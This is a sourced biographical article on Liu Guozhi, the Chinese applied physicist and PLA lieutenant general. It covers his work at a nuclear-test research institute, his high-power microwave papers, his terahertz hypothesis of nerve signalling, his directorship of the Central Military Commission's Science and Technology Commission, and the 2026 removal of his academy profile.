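# Liu Guozhi: from nuclear-test research to director of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission

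## Who is Liu Guozhi, and how did he come to work on China's nuclear tests?

Liu Guozhi (刘国治, born November 1960) is an applied physicist and a lieutenant general in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). In January 2016 he became the first director of the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (the Commission), a new body at the top of the military. Before that he had directed the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology (NINT), a PLA research institute, and commanded the base responsible for China's nuclear tests. He researched high-power microwaves, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2009. In August 2026 Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* reported that two successive heads of the Commission had lost their places in the national academies without an official announcement.

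China Daily's conference speaker profile, *Liu Guozhi* (2022), lists his posts in order but without dates. The years below come from press notices of his appointments and from short, widely circulated chronologies.

| Post | Years |
|---|---|
| Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, eventually as director | from 1986, perhaps to 2002; directorship undated |
| Nuclear test base, deputy commander and then commander | undated |
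| General Armament Department, deputy head | from December 2010 |
| General Armament Department, director of its science committee | July or September 2014 to January 2016 |
| Central Military Commission, director of the Science and Technology Commission | January 2016 to 2021 |
| PLA Academy of Military Science, research fellow | in post in December 2022 |

### The commission, the weapons department and the ranks

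The Chinese Communist Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs. McFadden, Fassler and Godby (2019), in *The New PLA Leadership*, call the CMC China's highest military decision-making body. It had eleven members before the 2016 reorganisation, according to Saunders, Ding and colleagues (2019) in *Central Military Commission Reforms*. At full strength, it now has seven.

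Until that reorganisation, four general departments ran much of the PLA's business under the CMC. One of them, the General Armament Department (GAD), was in charge of developing and buying weapons. The reform replaced all four with 15 smaller departments, commissions and offices directly under the CMC, including the Commission. The GAD had its own science and technology committee, which Liu headed just before he took over the Commission. English texts, including China Daily's, often translate both names as "Science and Technology Committee", but the two are separate bodies at different levels of the hierarchy.

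Liu is a lieutenant general, the middle of the PLA's three general-officer ranks, above major general and below general. Full generals are few enough that the promotion of two officers to that rank in July 2026 made international news, as in Michigan Public's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026). Lin Junde, an expert on the mechanics of explosions who worked at the desert test base for 52 years, was a major general, one rank below Liu, when he died in 2012.

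Lin was also an academician, which is the highest scientific title in China. Academicians are elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The title is an honour, not a job, and is separate from military rank, so an officer can hold it alongside a command.

### What the sources are like

The available sources on Liu are official biographies, brief press notices of his appointments and speaker profiles published by conference organisers. They give his titles but little other detail. China Daily's profile, for example, credits him with seven national prizes, five for progress in science and technology, one for natural science and one for an invention, but doesn't name the projects that won them. Secrecy is the likely reason, since he worked on nuclear testing and microwaves inside the PLA, though a speaker's profile would be short in any case.

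Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported on 3 September 2014 that Liu had become director of the GAD's science committee. The Paper, a Shanghai news site, reported his move to the Commission on 11 January 2016, the same day the 15 new bodies became public. Liu may have been appointed to either post before the press reported it, which could be why some chronologies start the GAD committee post in July 2014 and others in September.

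Official biographies can also be taken down. Caixin reported that the Chinese Academy of Engineering recently removed the profile of Zhao Xiaozhe, the vice admiral who followed Liu at the Commission. An academy's online biography is often the fullest account of a military scientist, so when one is removed, later writers lose a source, in addition to the scientist losing a title.

### From Liaoning to Tsinghua

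Liu comes from Jin County, now the city of Linghai, in the north-eastern province of Liaoning. He earned a bachelor's degree in 1983, a master's in 1986 and a doctorate in 1992, all at Tsinghua University in Beijing. China Daily gives those years but not his department or subject.

The first date probably means he entered the university in the autumn of 1978, at seventeen. Tsinghua students of that period took five years to complete a first degree. Tsinghua University's *工物系“安老项目”基金捐赠仪式举行* (2023), an alumni newsletter from the Department of Engineering Physics, describes the reunion of 65 people who arrived in the autumn of 1978 and graduated in 1983. They were the first students in the department's five specialities after China restored the university entrance examination.

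Liu's department and subject as a student at Tsinghua are uncertain. Engineering Physics is the obvious candidate, because Tsinghua founded it in 1956 to develop atomic energy science and the department's brochure lists him as a jointly appointed professor (Tsinghua University, 2017). But a professorship in 2017 is weak evidence of where he studied in 1978, and as a microwave specialist he could just as well have trained in an electronics department.

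Liu went to NINT in 1986, an unusual step for a Tsinghua graduate if the brochure is right about the period. It says that from the 1980s very few of the university's graduates went to work at the country's important nuclear organisations. A decade after Liu's move, the department began to address this through contracts, under which employers paid students' fees and living costs in return for at least five years of work. The China National Nuclear Corporation did so from 1996, and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, from 2000. China Daily's profile gives no reason for Liu's move, which may not have been his choice.

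He received his doctorate six years after he started at NINT, so he must have earned it while working there or on leave, but the dates alone don't show which.

### The institute that measured the explosions

NINT provided diagnostic support for nuclear weapons tests and had more than 700 research staff, according to *Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology (NINT)*, a page last updated in March 2000 by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington. Diagnostics are the measurements designers use to learn how much energy a device released, how quickly, and in what kinds of radiation. Some come from instruments that record a signal lasting a tiny fraction of a second, and others from later chemical analysis of the radioactive debris. FAS lists pulsed-beam measurement, radiochemistry and the physics of explosions among the institute's fields, all of which suit this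 work.

NINT's researchers also studied what a nuclear explosion does to equipment. They analysed, for instance, the electromagnetic pulse that arises when a burst of X-rays strikes the surface of a satellite or a missile. Their machines for imitating radiation in the laboratory included two electron-beam accelerators listed by FAS, one rated at 0.9 million volts and 0.9 million amperes and the other at 1 million volts and 30,000 amperes. Multiplying voltage by current gives a beam power of about 800 billion watts for the larger machine and 30 billion for the smaller. No power station could supply that directly, so such machines store electrical energy over a longer time and release it in an extremely short burst. This technology, called pulsed power, also drives most high-power microwave sources, which NINT was working on too.

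China conducted its last nuclear test in 1996, ten years after Liu joined. That same year, countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. NINT's skills were also useful for verifying the ban, since people who know how to detect traces of their own explosions can look for those of other countries. By 2000, FAS was describing the institute as having a key role in this work. FAS also reported a completed contract between NINT and Australia's radiation protection agency for two vehicles equipped to detect and monitor radioactive contamination.

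The US government still did not regard NINT as a civilian laboratory. In May 1999 the Commerce Department added it and five other Chinese organisations to the Entity List, citing concerns about missile proliferation. Exporters then needed a licence to send NINT any goods subject to US export controls.

Simulation was growing at the same time. In the late 1990s the institute was building a pulsed reactor, which produces short bursts of neutrons and gamma rays, and a laboratory for studying radiation effects. Two decades later, Cong (2020) wrote *Review of Chinese pulsed power science and technology* at a state key laboratory at NINT devoted to simulating intense pulsed radiation and its effects. The end of testing probably helped push the institute from real explosions to simulated ones, but FAS gives no dates for the big accelerators, and some may have been running well before 1996.

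NINT also did non-nuclear work. FAS mentions a remote-control system for a city's water supply, a wireless network for a tax bureau and equipment to regulate temperature and humidity in cotton mills. Its work on microwave weapons lasted longer. Popular Science's *China’s new microwave weapon can disable missiles and paralyze tanks* describes a device small enough to fit on a laboratory bench, which a NINT team under Huang Wenhua had worked on for more than six years.

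### The base at Malan

The explosions took place at Lop Nur, in the desert of Xinjiang in China's far west. Atomic Archive's *PRC's Nuclear Facilities* lists the site as Base 21. China detonated its first device there on 16 October 1964, on a tower about 100 metres high, with a yield of 22 kilotons. The usual count from then until 1996 is 45 tests, 23 of them in the atmosphere, though some lists include 47. The largest had a yield of 4 megatons.

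The people who ran the tests lived in Malan, a town built for the purpose that did not appear on any map of China. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* recounts a visit by the American scientist Danny Stillman, whose party drove for six hours through mountains and desert after landing to reach the town. About 2,000 members of the PLA and perhaps 8,000 civilians lived there. The visitors' interpreters normally translated large numbers of American publications into Chinese for the scientists at the base.

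The exact relationship between the institute and the base is hard to establish. FAS's *Malan* (2000) calls the institute the primary support facility for the Lop Nur test site and says it kept an archive on nuclear explosions and the weapons research connected with the tests. So the base ran the site, and the institute supplied the measurements and much of the science. *Malan* places the institute near Malan, but the FAS page on NINT, updated less than three weeks earlier, places it "probably" just outside Xi'an, well over a thousand kilometres to the east. Cong's 2020 paper gives a Xi'an address with the same postcode that FAS printed, so Xi'an is right for the later period. The Malan location may be an earlier home or a second site. It is therefore uncertain which location Liu reported to in 1986 and how close he was to the explosions in his first years.

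### Director, then commander

Liu became director of NINT and then moved to the base, first as deputy commander and later as commander. China Daily lists the posts of director and commander in that order but omits deputy commander. Available chronologies place him at the institute from 1986 to 2002, but they list the institute and the base in a single entry, so it is unclear whether he left NINT in 2002, joined the base that year, or both. The next firm date is December 2010, when he became a deputy head of the GAD.

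During that gap, Liu was a delegate to the Party's 17th National Congress in 2007 and was elected to the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2009. Neither fact shows which post he held at the time. He may well have been at the base from about 2002 until 2010, but this is inferred from the absence of any other known post in those years.

His first ten years at NINT overlapped with the last ten years of Chinese testing, so he quite possibly worked on measurements for one or more of the explosions. The overlap does not show that he did, and China Daily's generous profile credits him with pioneering microwave technology in China but does not connect him with any particular test.

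If the 2002 date is roughly right, Liu took command of a test base that had not carried out a nuclear explosion for about six years. The site stayed open, however. In *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear tests*, Broad, Buckley and Corum describe a drilling rig at Lop Nur that had recently bored a vertical shaft estimated to be at least a third of a mile deep, which they take as the strongest evidence yet that Beijing was considering new tests. They were writing nearly sixty years after the first Chinese bomb and more than a decade after Liu had moved to the GAD.

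## What did Liu Guozhi contribute as a physicist?

Liu's published research is about intense electron beams, the microwaves they can produce and, from 2018, electromagnetic signals in nerves. China Daily calls him an "applied physicist", which fits him better than "nuclear physicist", the label his early postings might suggest.

### How a high-power microwave source works

A high-power microwave source, like NINT's big accelerators, starts with pulsed power. Capacitors, for example, release stored energy in a pulse, and further stages, which Cong describes, compress the pulse to billionths of a second. The pulse pulls electrons out of a metal surface and accelerates them into a beam. As the beam passes through a specially shaped tube, it gives up part of its energy as microwaves, which leave through an antenna.

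If the pulse has a voltage of 1 million volts and a current of 10,000 amperes, the beam power is 10 billion watts, or 10 gigawatts. If 30% of that becomes microwaves, the output is 3 gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors supply. But a pulse of 30 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) at that power carries only 90 joules, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for nine seconds.

Each pulse carries so little energy that engineers try to fire many pulses a second. At 100 pulses a second, the source in the example would average 9 kilowatts. NINT has developed drivers for repeated pulses since 2000, according to Cong. One of them, Huyang 200, produces pulses of 210,000 volts and 1,000 amperes that last 35 nanoseconds. It ran for 30 seconds at 2,000 pulses a second, with an average power above 10 kilowatts. At 300 pulses a second, it can run for more than 12 hours.

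NINT already had pulsed-power machines that imitated the radiation from a nuclear explosion by firing an intense electron beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. Cong dates the institute's million-ampere accelerator, Flash II, to the 1990s. Qiu Aici and colleagues published a paper on it in 1991, so the institute was working on large electron-beam machines well before China's last test in 1996. In 1995 NINT also built a 1-million-volt simulator of the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Building a microwave source requires much of the same knowledge as making these pulses.

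### The microwave papers

Liu Guozhi is a common name, and many journals print only "G. Z. Liu", so the best way to identify his papers is by their co-authors. In 1992, the year of his doctorate, he was first author of a paper on a 1.5-tesla pulsed magnet, whose field was about 30,000 times as strong as the Earth's. Qiu Aici was a co-author, which links the paper to NINT. The electrons in a beam repel one another, and a strong magnetic field along the beam keeps them from spreading. Cong cites the magnet paper together with the one on Flash II, so the magnet was probably part of the same programme.

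From about 2000, Liu and Chen Changhua published a series of papers on the relativistic backward-wave oscillator, a standard type of high-power microwave source. Its electrons travel close to the speed of light (about 94% at 1 million volts) through a tube with a rippled wall. The ripples slow the microwave enough for the beam to keep pace with it and transfer energy to it. The wave's energy flows backwards, against the beam, and bunches the arriving electrons together. The bunches strengthen the wave, so the oscillation builds up without an outside signal.

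The first paper, in 2000, was about how the guiding magnetic field affects the microwave power. Liu was first author of the next, in 2001, on an oscillator with a coaxial extractor, which takes the microwaves out. A 2002 paper described an oscillator that fires repeatedly in the X band, at around 10 gigahertz. Its co-authors included W. H. Huang, presumably the Huang Wenhua who later led NINT's work on a bench-sized microwave weapon. In 2005 Chen, Liu and others published a design for the first section of the rippled tube. Liu also co-wrote a Chinese book on high-power microwave sources, published in 2007.

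Two later papers deal with limits on the power a source can deliver. One is a 2011 review of microwave windows by Chang Chao, Liu, Tang Chuanxiang and others, which appears in Cambridge Core's *Crossref Citations*, a list of publications that cite an earlier article. A window lets microwaves out of the source while keeping air out of its vacuum. If the field at the window's surface is too strong, a few loose electrons set off an avalanche, and the resulting plasma blocks the rest of the pulse. A better oscillator then can't increase the power delivered.

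Another way to get more power is to combine several oscillators, which works best if their waves rise and fall together. Where their beams overlap, four equal sources in step can produce 16 times the intensity of one, compared with an average of four times if they are out of step. The same list includes a 2012 paper by Song Wei, Liu and others on locking oscillators together beyond "Adler's condition", the classic rule that an oscillator will lock to an outside signal only if the signal is strong enough for the gap between their frequencies. Liu, by then a deputy head of the GAD, is listed last of six authors. That place often goes to a senior colleague, so it's hard to tell how much of the research he did himself.

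The papers partly support China Daily's description of Liu as a microwave pioneer, since he was working on the necessary equipment by 1992 and on the sources themselves by 2000. But he was probably one of several pioneers, because Cong gives joint credit for extending Chinese pulsed power into high-power microwaves to NINT, the China Academy of Engineering Physics and the National University of Defense Technology. That university has an institute devoted to the subject, and *Recent studies on pulsed power technology in National University of Defense Technology* reviews the institute's last ten years of work.

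### The prizes and the academy

Most of Liu's seven national prizes are National Science and Technology Progress Awards, which usually go to applied research and engineering. That fits a career spent building equipment. Large engineering projects usually have many contributors, and without dates or project names it isn't possible to work out Liu's share in the winning work or match any of the prizes to a paper.

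The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected Liu in 2009, after the oscillator papers and nine years before he published his ideas about nerves. It must therefore have elected him for his earlier work, most likely on microwaves, though it may also have considered research he could not publish. His public profiles don't include the division that elected him or its citation.

### A hypothesis about nerves

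In 2018, while he headed the Commission, Liu published a two-page article in *Chinese Science Bulletin* about the physical mechanism of the vertebrate nervous system. His central conjecture was that nerves carry information as electromagnetic waves at terahertz and infrared frequencies, alongside the familiar electrical impulses. Terahertz waves lie between microwaves and infrared light, so the physics was not far from his old field.

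In the textbook account, a nerve impulse is a change of tens of millivolts in the voltage across a cell's membrane, lasting about a thousandth of a second. Ions flow through channels in the membrane, which changes the voltage nearby and opens the next channels. Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath, called myelin, with small gaps called nodes of Ranvier. Most of the channels are at these nodes, and the impulse in effect jumps from one node to the next. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the impulse as the behaviour of an electrical circuit, and most models still follow theirs.

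*A new viewpoint and model of neural signal generation and transmission* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) contains the fullest public account of Liu's alternative. Liu is a corresponding author, listed at Tsinghua's Department of Engineering Physics. Tang Chuanxiang and Chang Chao, his co-authors on the microwave-window review, also co-wrote this paper, so this is the same Liu. The National Defense Technology Innovation Special Zone helped fund the work.

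Xiang and colleagues argue that signals at around a thousand cycles a second, moving at about 20 metres a second, carry too little information for learning or reasoning. Fields at such low frequencies also extend over metres, so neighbouring neurons ought to disturb one another, whereas terahertz fields die away over much shorter distances. The interactions of ions with water and with their channels have characteristic energies in the terahertz to mid-infrared range, so waves of those frequencies should couple to them easily.

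These arguments are suggestive at best. The brain has tens of billions of neurons working in parallel, so the low capacity of a single fibre doesn't tightly limit what the whole can do. Easy coupling to water is also a problem for the hypothesis. Meiting Liu, Juntao Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Recent advances and research progress on microsystems and bioeffects of terahertz neuromodulation* that water absorbs terahertz waves strongly and turns their energy into heat. Xiang and colleagues try to avoid this loss by supposing that water molecules next to the membrane form an ordered layer, which absorbs less.

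Their model splits the current of ions through the membrane into a slow part, ⟨J⟩, and a fast part that oscillates at terahertz frequencies. Each part produces its own field. For the slow part, the membrane voltage U obeys

C ∂U/∂t = σ ∂²U/∂x² + ⟨J⟩,

where C stands for capacitance, σ for conductivity and x for distance along the fibre. This is the same cable equation that conventional models use. Only the fast part is new.

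In the paper's one experiment, the group placed sciatic nerves from bullfrogs in a salt solution, changed its temperature and measured how fast impulses travelled. Below 32 °C the speed generally rose with temperature, and the measurements agreed well with the calculated curve. Above that, the data were too limited to settle the relationship. But the speed of the impulse comes from the slow part of the model, so the result would look much the same without a terahertz wave. The group also chose the fibre diameter that made the curve fit best in each of four runs, and got values from 11.9 to 20.0 micrometres. The group did not measure a terahertz signal, and wrote that its theoretical predictions still need experimental tests.

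Xiang and colleagues estimate that any such signal would have a power of only tens of femtowatts, or about a hundred-trillionth of a watt, at room temperature. Warm tissue gives off random radiation in the same band. By a standard estimate, this thermal noise comes to a few billionths of a watt per terahertz of bandwidth in a single guided wave, around 100,000 times the proposed signal. A receiver can sometimes recover a signal from noise that strong, but a nerve would need some mechanism for doing so.

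Better evidence comes from a 2019 paper on myelin with Liu as first author. *A PML method for signal-propagation problems in axon* (2022) summarises its main finding, that myelin has a significantly higher refractive index than the axon, the core of the nerve fibre, at certain terahertz and infrared frequencies. A similar difference traps light in an optical fibre, whose core has a higher refractive index than its surroundings. *Dielectric dispersion characteristics of the phospholipid bilayer with subnanometer resolution* calls what seems to be the same experiment, on frog sciatic nerve, a major step forward, but adds that the best frequency band for signals remains unknown. The measurement makes it plausible that myelin could guide such waves, but doesn't show whether a living nerve produces them.

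The idea of myelin as a waveguide also predated Liu's conjectures. *Natural electromagnetic waveguide structures based on myelin sheath in the neural system* proposed it in 2012, six years earlier. In that account, the fluids on either side of the membrane act like the two metal plates of a conventional waveguide, and a thicker sheath guides the pulse more efficiently. Liu's group added measurements and its own model of how moving ions might generate the waves.

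Other experiments are less direct evidence for the hypothesis than they may seem. *Photons detected in the active nerve by photographic technique* reports light from a working nerve, but photographic chemistry normally responds to visible light, whose photons have about 50 times the energy of a 10-terahertz photon. Studies have also found that terahertz waves from an outside source affect neurons. *Advances in Terahertz Biophysics and Chemistry* cites one in which radiation at 34.5 terahertz promoted the growth of neurons and the connections between them. But a cell can respond to radiation without using it to communicate, as skin cells do in sunlight.

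The most recent support from outside Liu's group is a computer simulation by Song, Xu and Xu (2026), *Simulation of Neural Signals’ Spectrum and Transmission*. They modelled one node of Ranvier followed by a millimetre of myelin and varied the node's length. Earlier work had found that real impulses travel fastest when the nodes are about 1.5 to 2 micrometres long. In the simulation, a 20-terahertz signal was strongest with a 2-micrometre node, while a signal at 100,000 cycles a second grew stronger as the node got longer. Song and colleagues conclude that the main signals may well be in the terahertz band.

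Conventional models also predict a best node length, so the peak alone doesn't show which theory is right. In conventional models, the best length should change with the thickness of the axon and its sheath, while in the terahertz simulation it hardly does. Song and colleagues cite measurements in adult rats that found no significant link between node length and axon diameter. This supports the terahertz theory only weakly, because real nodes need not have the length that gives the highest speed. Even at terahertz frequencies, no more than about a ten-thousandth of the power got through the simulated millimetre of myelin, so each node would have to regenerate the signal.

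Song and colleagues acknowledge that current instruments cannot measure these waves directly, because they are weak and fade quickly in the fluid around the cells. Simulations have also given different frequencies. Song and colleagues cite another group that found the best transmission between a thousand and a million cycles a second, far below the band Liu proposed.

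## How did he rise to head the military's top science body?

Liu became a deputy head of the GAD in December 2010 and took over its science committee, the PLA's main scientific advisory body, in 2014. When he became the first director of the Commission in January 2016, he was largely keeping a job whose status had risen, because the 2016 reform took the committee out of the GAD and put it directly under the CMC.

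### Deputy head of the weapons department

The PLA set up the GAD in 1998. It developed and bought weapons for the whole military and also supervised the ground forces' equipment. Cheung (2019) argues in *Keeping Up with the Jundui* that this second role biased the GAD towards the army and hampered its management for the whole military. Before the reform, the GAD's head had a seat on the CMC, so Liu, as a deputy head, worked directly under a CMC member.

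The nuclear test base was one of the GAD's installations, so Liu's promotion took him from running the base to helping run the department in charge of it. Li Shangfu, who later headed the GAD's successor, rose in a similar way. According to Cheung, Li spent much of his career in the space-launch system before he became a deputy head of the GAD.

December 2010 is the least well supported of the three dates, because the chronologies that give it don't cite a report. China Daily lists the post but doesn't give its date or specify which part of the department's work Liu supervised.

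His promotions in rank are even harder to date, because his profiles don't say when he became a major general or a lieutenant general. The best evidence is a headline in The Paper, which shows that he was a lieutenant general by 11 January 2016. Deputy heads of the GAD usually held that rank, so he may have received it soon after December 2010.

### Director of the GAD's science committee

In 2014 Liu replaced Li Andong as director of the GAD's science committee. Li, a full general 14 years older than Liu, had been a deputy head of the GAD since December 2000. Li held both posts at the end of his career, so Liu may also have remained a deputy head after taking over the committee.

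Caixin's notice shows only that Liu had the job by 3 September 2014. Saunders and colleagues give just the year, relying on a China Youth Online article from 12 January 2016 about the generals who moved to the CMC's new bodies.

The committee advised the PLA's leaders on weapons development and linked the armed forces with the defence industry. Its director needed to understand the technology and be senior enough to deal with generals and the heads of large state companies. Liu had scientific standing as a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and he had run a research institute and a military base. Cheung stresses Liu's long career in high-technology research.

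Cheung is also more specific than China Daily about Liu's training. He says Liu's doctorate was in physics and lists accelerator physics and high-power microwaves among his areas of expertise. Liu therefore more likely studied in Tsinghua's Department of Engineering Physics than in an electronics department, though this isn't certain.

Liu took over the committee as Xi was asking more of the military's scientists. In August 2014 Xi led a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, on military innovation around the world. He said military technology was changing with a speed and breadth rarely seen since the Second World War. In December he spoke to the leaders of the PLA's weapons organisations and the defence industry, praising their achievements and urging them to work faster. He also called for "unifying thinking", which Cheung reads as a possible hint that they disagreed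 about the coming reforms.

### The reform of 2016

In March 2014, before Liu's appointment, the CMC created a leading group under Xi to design the reform. According to Cheung, the group held more than 800 forums and seminars involving 690 military units. It approved a plan in July 2015, and the CMC released it at a conference that November. The weapons organisations changed at the end of the year, shortly before the 15 new bodies became public.

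The reform abolished the GAD and divided its work among several bodies:

| Part of the GAD's work | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Research, development and testing of weapons; management of procurement | CMC Equipment Development Department |
| Equipment for the ground forces | New army headquarters |
| Running space operations | Mostly the Strategic Support Force, a new branch of the PLA |
| Science and technology committee | Directly under the CMC, as the Commission |

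The Equipment Development Department was the GAD's main successor, and the GAD's last head, Zhang Youxia, became its first director. Its mandate was to manage weapons development centrally for the whole PLA. Cheung thought it had a better chance of doing so than the GAD, which had also had to look after the ground forces. But the navy, air force and other services kept their own armament departments, and he expected much to depend on how well the new department worked with them.

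Sources differ on how new the Commission was. The Paper's headline calls it newly formed. Cheung writes that the reform elevated and renamed the old committee, while Saunders and colleagues describe a transfer, after which Liu "remained" director. All three accounts fit with calling him the Commission's first director, as long as that doesn't suggest he built an organisation from nothing. The arrangement had a precedent in the CMC's own Science, Technology and Equipment Commission, which the CMC merged with other bodies in 1982.

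The Commission ranks tenth among the 15 new bodies in the official order of precedence, which Saunders and colleagues follow. The Equipment Development Department ranks fifth. The Commission's grade is deputy theatre command, one step below the five regional commands that direct the PLA's operations. Liu was a lieutenant general when he took the post and still held that rank when he left in 2021.

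### Why put a science body directly under the CMC?

Saunders and colleagues attribute the move to civil-military integration, the policy of using civilian resources and technology for military purposes. Many of the technologies the PLA wanted came from universities and private companies, which did not fit easily into a system built around state-owned weapons makers. A commission directly under the CMC could deal with them on behalf of the whole military.

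Cheung sees the move as a sign that Xi was serious about more advanced research. For years China had imported foreign technology, absorbed it and then improved on it. Xi argued that this no longer worked well because foreign countries had become much less willing to sell their most important technologies, so China would have to invent its own. On Cheung's reading, the Commission's job was to coordinate that effort and guide it from a high level.

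These explanations fit together, since civilian laboratories were one place where original inventions might come from. The change may also have made the Commission's advice more independent. Inside the GAD, the science committee advised on weapons that its own department developed and bought. If the committee thought a project was a poor idea, its director would have had to tell his own superiors. Saunders and colleagues argue similarly about the military's auditors and discipline inspectors, who can now report to the CMC's leaders without interference from the people above them. They don't apply the argument to the science body, but it carries over fairly well.

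There is good reason to doubt how much the new position was worth. Xi, as CMC chairman, is supposed to make all the important military decisions, but Saunders and colleagues question how much time he can give them. Fifteen bodies report to the CMC, so direct access is useful only if someone there has time to listen. Saunders and colleagues also cite a PLA source who said that many of Xi's senior appointees were inexperienced and tended to pass decisions upwards. Cheung calls his own early judgements about the reform speculative.

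### What the Commission did under Liu

Drawing on a January 2016 Ministry of National Defense press conference, Saunders and colleagues say the Commission continued the old committee's advisory and liaison work. They also expected it to promote cooperation between military and civilian researchers and give stronger high-level guidance to research, development and testing.

The Equipment Development Department kept much of the practical work. For example, Kania (2017) reports in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of the PLA's approach to artificial intelligence, that the department and the services' own equipment departments funded military applications of the technology under the national plan for 2016 to 2020. So the Commission influenced the direction of research, but other bodies controlled large parts of the budget.

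It was not the only source of scientific advice either. In June 2015 the state agency that regulates the defence industry announced its own strategy committee, which included ten academicians, to advise the country's leaders on defence research over the next 20 to 30 years. Cheung also lists officials from the PLA's weapons organisations as members. This presumably helped the two sides coordinate, but their responsibilities still overlapped.

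The National Defense Technology Innovation Special Zone, a programme from Liu's tenure that supports early-stage work with possible military uses, helped fund the 2020 paper on his theory of nerve signals. Chinese universities commonly list the programme's grants as coming from the Commission. If this grant did too, the body Liu led helped pay for a study of his own hypothesis. The paper's acknowledgements don't show who approved the money or whether he had any part in the decision.

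Liu also stayed in his post longer than most of his peers. In February 2019, Saunders and colleagues published an account that names replacements for the first heads of ten of the 15 bodies. Some of those first heads had moved to other posts, one had retired, and those of the Joint Staff Department and the Political Work Department had become caught up in corruption investigations. The account lists no successor for Liu or the other four, and Liu served for about five years.

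### Party and legislative posts

Liu was a delegate to three successive national congresses of the Communist Party, the 17th in 2007, the 18th in 2012 and the 19th in 2017. Each congress has more than 2,000 delegates, including a large group from the PLA. Being a delegate shows that an officer is in good political standing, but it carries little influence of its own.

The 19th Congress also elected him a full member of the Party's Central Committee, and the state news agency Xinhua published the list of members on 24 October 2017. This group was much more select, with 204 full members and 172 alternates, who attend meetings but can't vote. The Central Committee is formally the Party's highest authority between congresses, but in practice it usually meets about once a year and mostly approves decisions a smaller group has already made.

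Seats on the Central Committee largely follow from the jobs people hold, and its full members include ministers, provincial leaders and senior commanders. Liu entered it only after he became head of the Commission, so his seat probably reflected the importance of that post as well as the leadership's trust in him. But the same job does not always bring the same status. Li Andong was a deputy head of the GAD throughout the terms of the 16th and 17th Central Committees, but he was a full member of the 16th and only an alternate member of the 17th.

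Full membership thus put Liu among the few hundred most senior people in the Party, though not among the handful who command the military. The same congress brought what McFadden and colleagues call dramatic changes to the CMC, but neither the director of the Science and Technology Commission nor the head of the Equipment Development Department had a seat on it.

Liu was also a deputy to the 12th National People's Congress, China's legislature, which served from 2013 to 2018. The congress has nearly 3,000 deputies, and the PLA elects its own delegation. It meets in full for about two weeks each March and almost always approves what the leadership proposes. One benefit of a seat for a military scientist is publicity, because Chinese newspapers interview many deputies during the session.

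Foreign writers most often cite Liu for a statement from one such article, that artificial intelligence will "lead to a profound military revolution". Kania takes it from a China Military Online report of 7 March 2017, published during the annual session. Two days earlier, Premier Li Keqiang had included AI in the government's work report for the first time. The headline identifies Liu as a congress deputy, so he was not announcing Commission policy, though his job there gave his opinion more weight. In Kania's summary, he expected AI to change how the military operates, what equipment it uses and how it generates combat power. He urged the PLA to take the chance for *wandao chaoche*, literally "overtaking on a bend", which here means passing a stronger rival while the technology is changing. In an earlier article, *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), Kania notes that his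 term for a military revolution, *junshi geming*, could also be translated as "revolution in military affairs". She treats his remarks as evidence of thinking at the PLA's highest levels, but she found no formal PLA strategy for AI at the time and thought that its officers probably disagreed. A later paper, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites Liu for the view that the military use of AI is a "rare opportunity". It loosely describes him as "formerly of the Central Military Commission", though he headed a body under the CMC and was never one of its members.

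## What has happened to him since he left the post?

Liu handed the Commission over to Zhao Xiaozhe in 2021 and went back to research. In March 2026 his profile disappeared from the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By early December 2026 there was no known official explanation, and no known finding against him by the Party, the PLA or a court.

### Back to research

Zhao is a naval officer who specializes in command-and-control systems. He had been a deputy director of the Commission since June 2018, so he had worked under Liu for about three years when he took over. Accounts of the handover give the year but not the month, so Liu was either 60 or 61 when he left. Officers of his grade usually retire at 63, so he left a little early, but not early enough to need a special explanation.

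In December 2022 China Daily listed him as a plenary speaker at a conference and gave his current job as research fellow at the PLA Academy of Military Science. The academy, the PLA's main research institution, worked mostly on strategy and doctrine until a 2017 reorganisation added institutes for science and technology. "Research fellow" probably translates *yanjiuyuan*, a rank equivalent to full professor.

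According to the profile, he had recently worked mainly on terahertz biophysics, the field of his hypothesis about nerves, and on complex systems. A complex system, such as a brain, has many interacting parts that together behave in ways no single part does. The profile doesn't indicate whether he was still on active service, and his later employment is unclear.

He had also left the Party's Central Committee by then. When the Party elected a new committee in October 2022, the Commission's seat went to Zhao. Caixin's Chinese-language report of 18 August 2026 describes Liu as a member of the 19th Central Committee and Zhao as a member of the 20th. Liu's departure from the committee affects how much anyone can infer from the lack of official news about him.

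### The missing profile

People noticed by 18 March 2026 that Liu's profile was gone from the Chinese Academy of Sciences site, though the academy may have removed it earlier. The South China Morning Post covered the removal under the headline *Liu Guozhi, once top PLA scientist, wiped off Chinese Academy of Sciences site*.

Five months later, when Zhao's name disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Engineering's list, Caixin reported that both men were missing from their academies' lists. Liu's absence is therefore unlikely to be a technical fault or a temporary edit.

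Caixin's English report claims more than its Chinese one. The English headline says the two former directors lost their "titles". The Chinese headline says the engineering academy took down Zhao's profile, and the Chinese text puts "disappeared" in quotation marks. The Chinese wording is the better guide, because outsiders can check only a list of names.

Liu's name is missing from the academy's website, but neither the revocation of his title nor a finding of wrongdoing has been established. Whoever runs the website can remove a page. Revoking the title takes a formal decision under the academy's statute, and a finding of wrongdoing comes from Party or military investigators, or from a court.

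### When an academician can lose the title

Retirement doesn't explain the missing name, because membership is a lifelong title conferred by the state, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Members* page.

Sun Zifa (2014), in *两院修章程立新规*, a China News Service report, quotes the rules on leaving that both academies adopted in June 2014. Under the Chinese Academy of Sciences' version, a member can lose the title in several ways:

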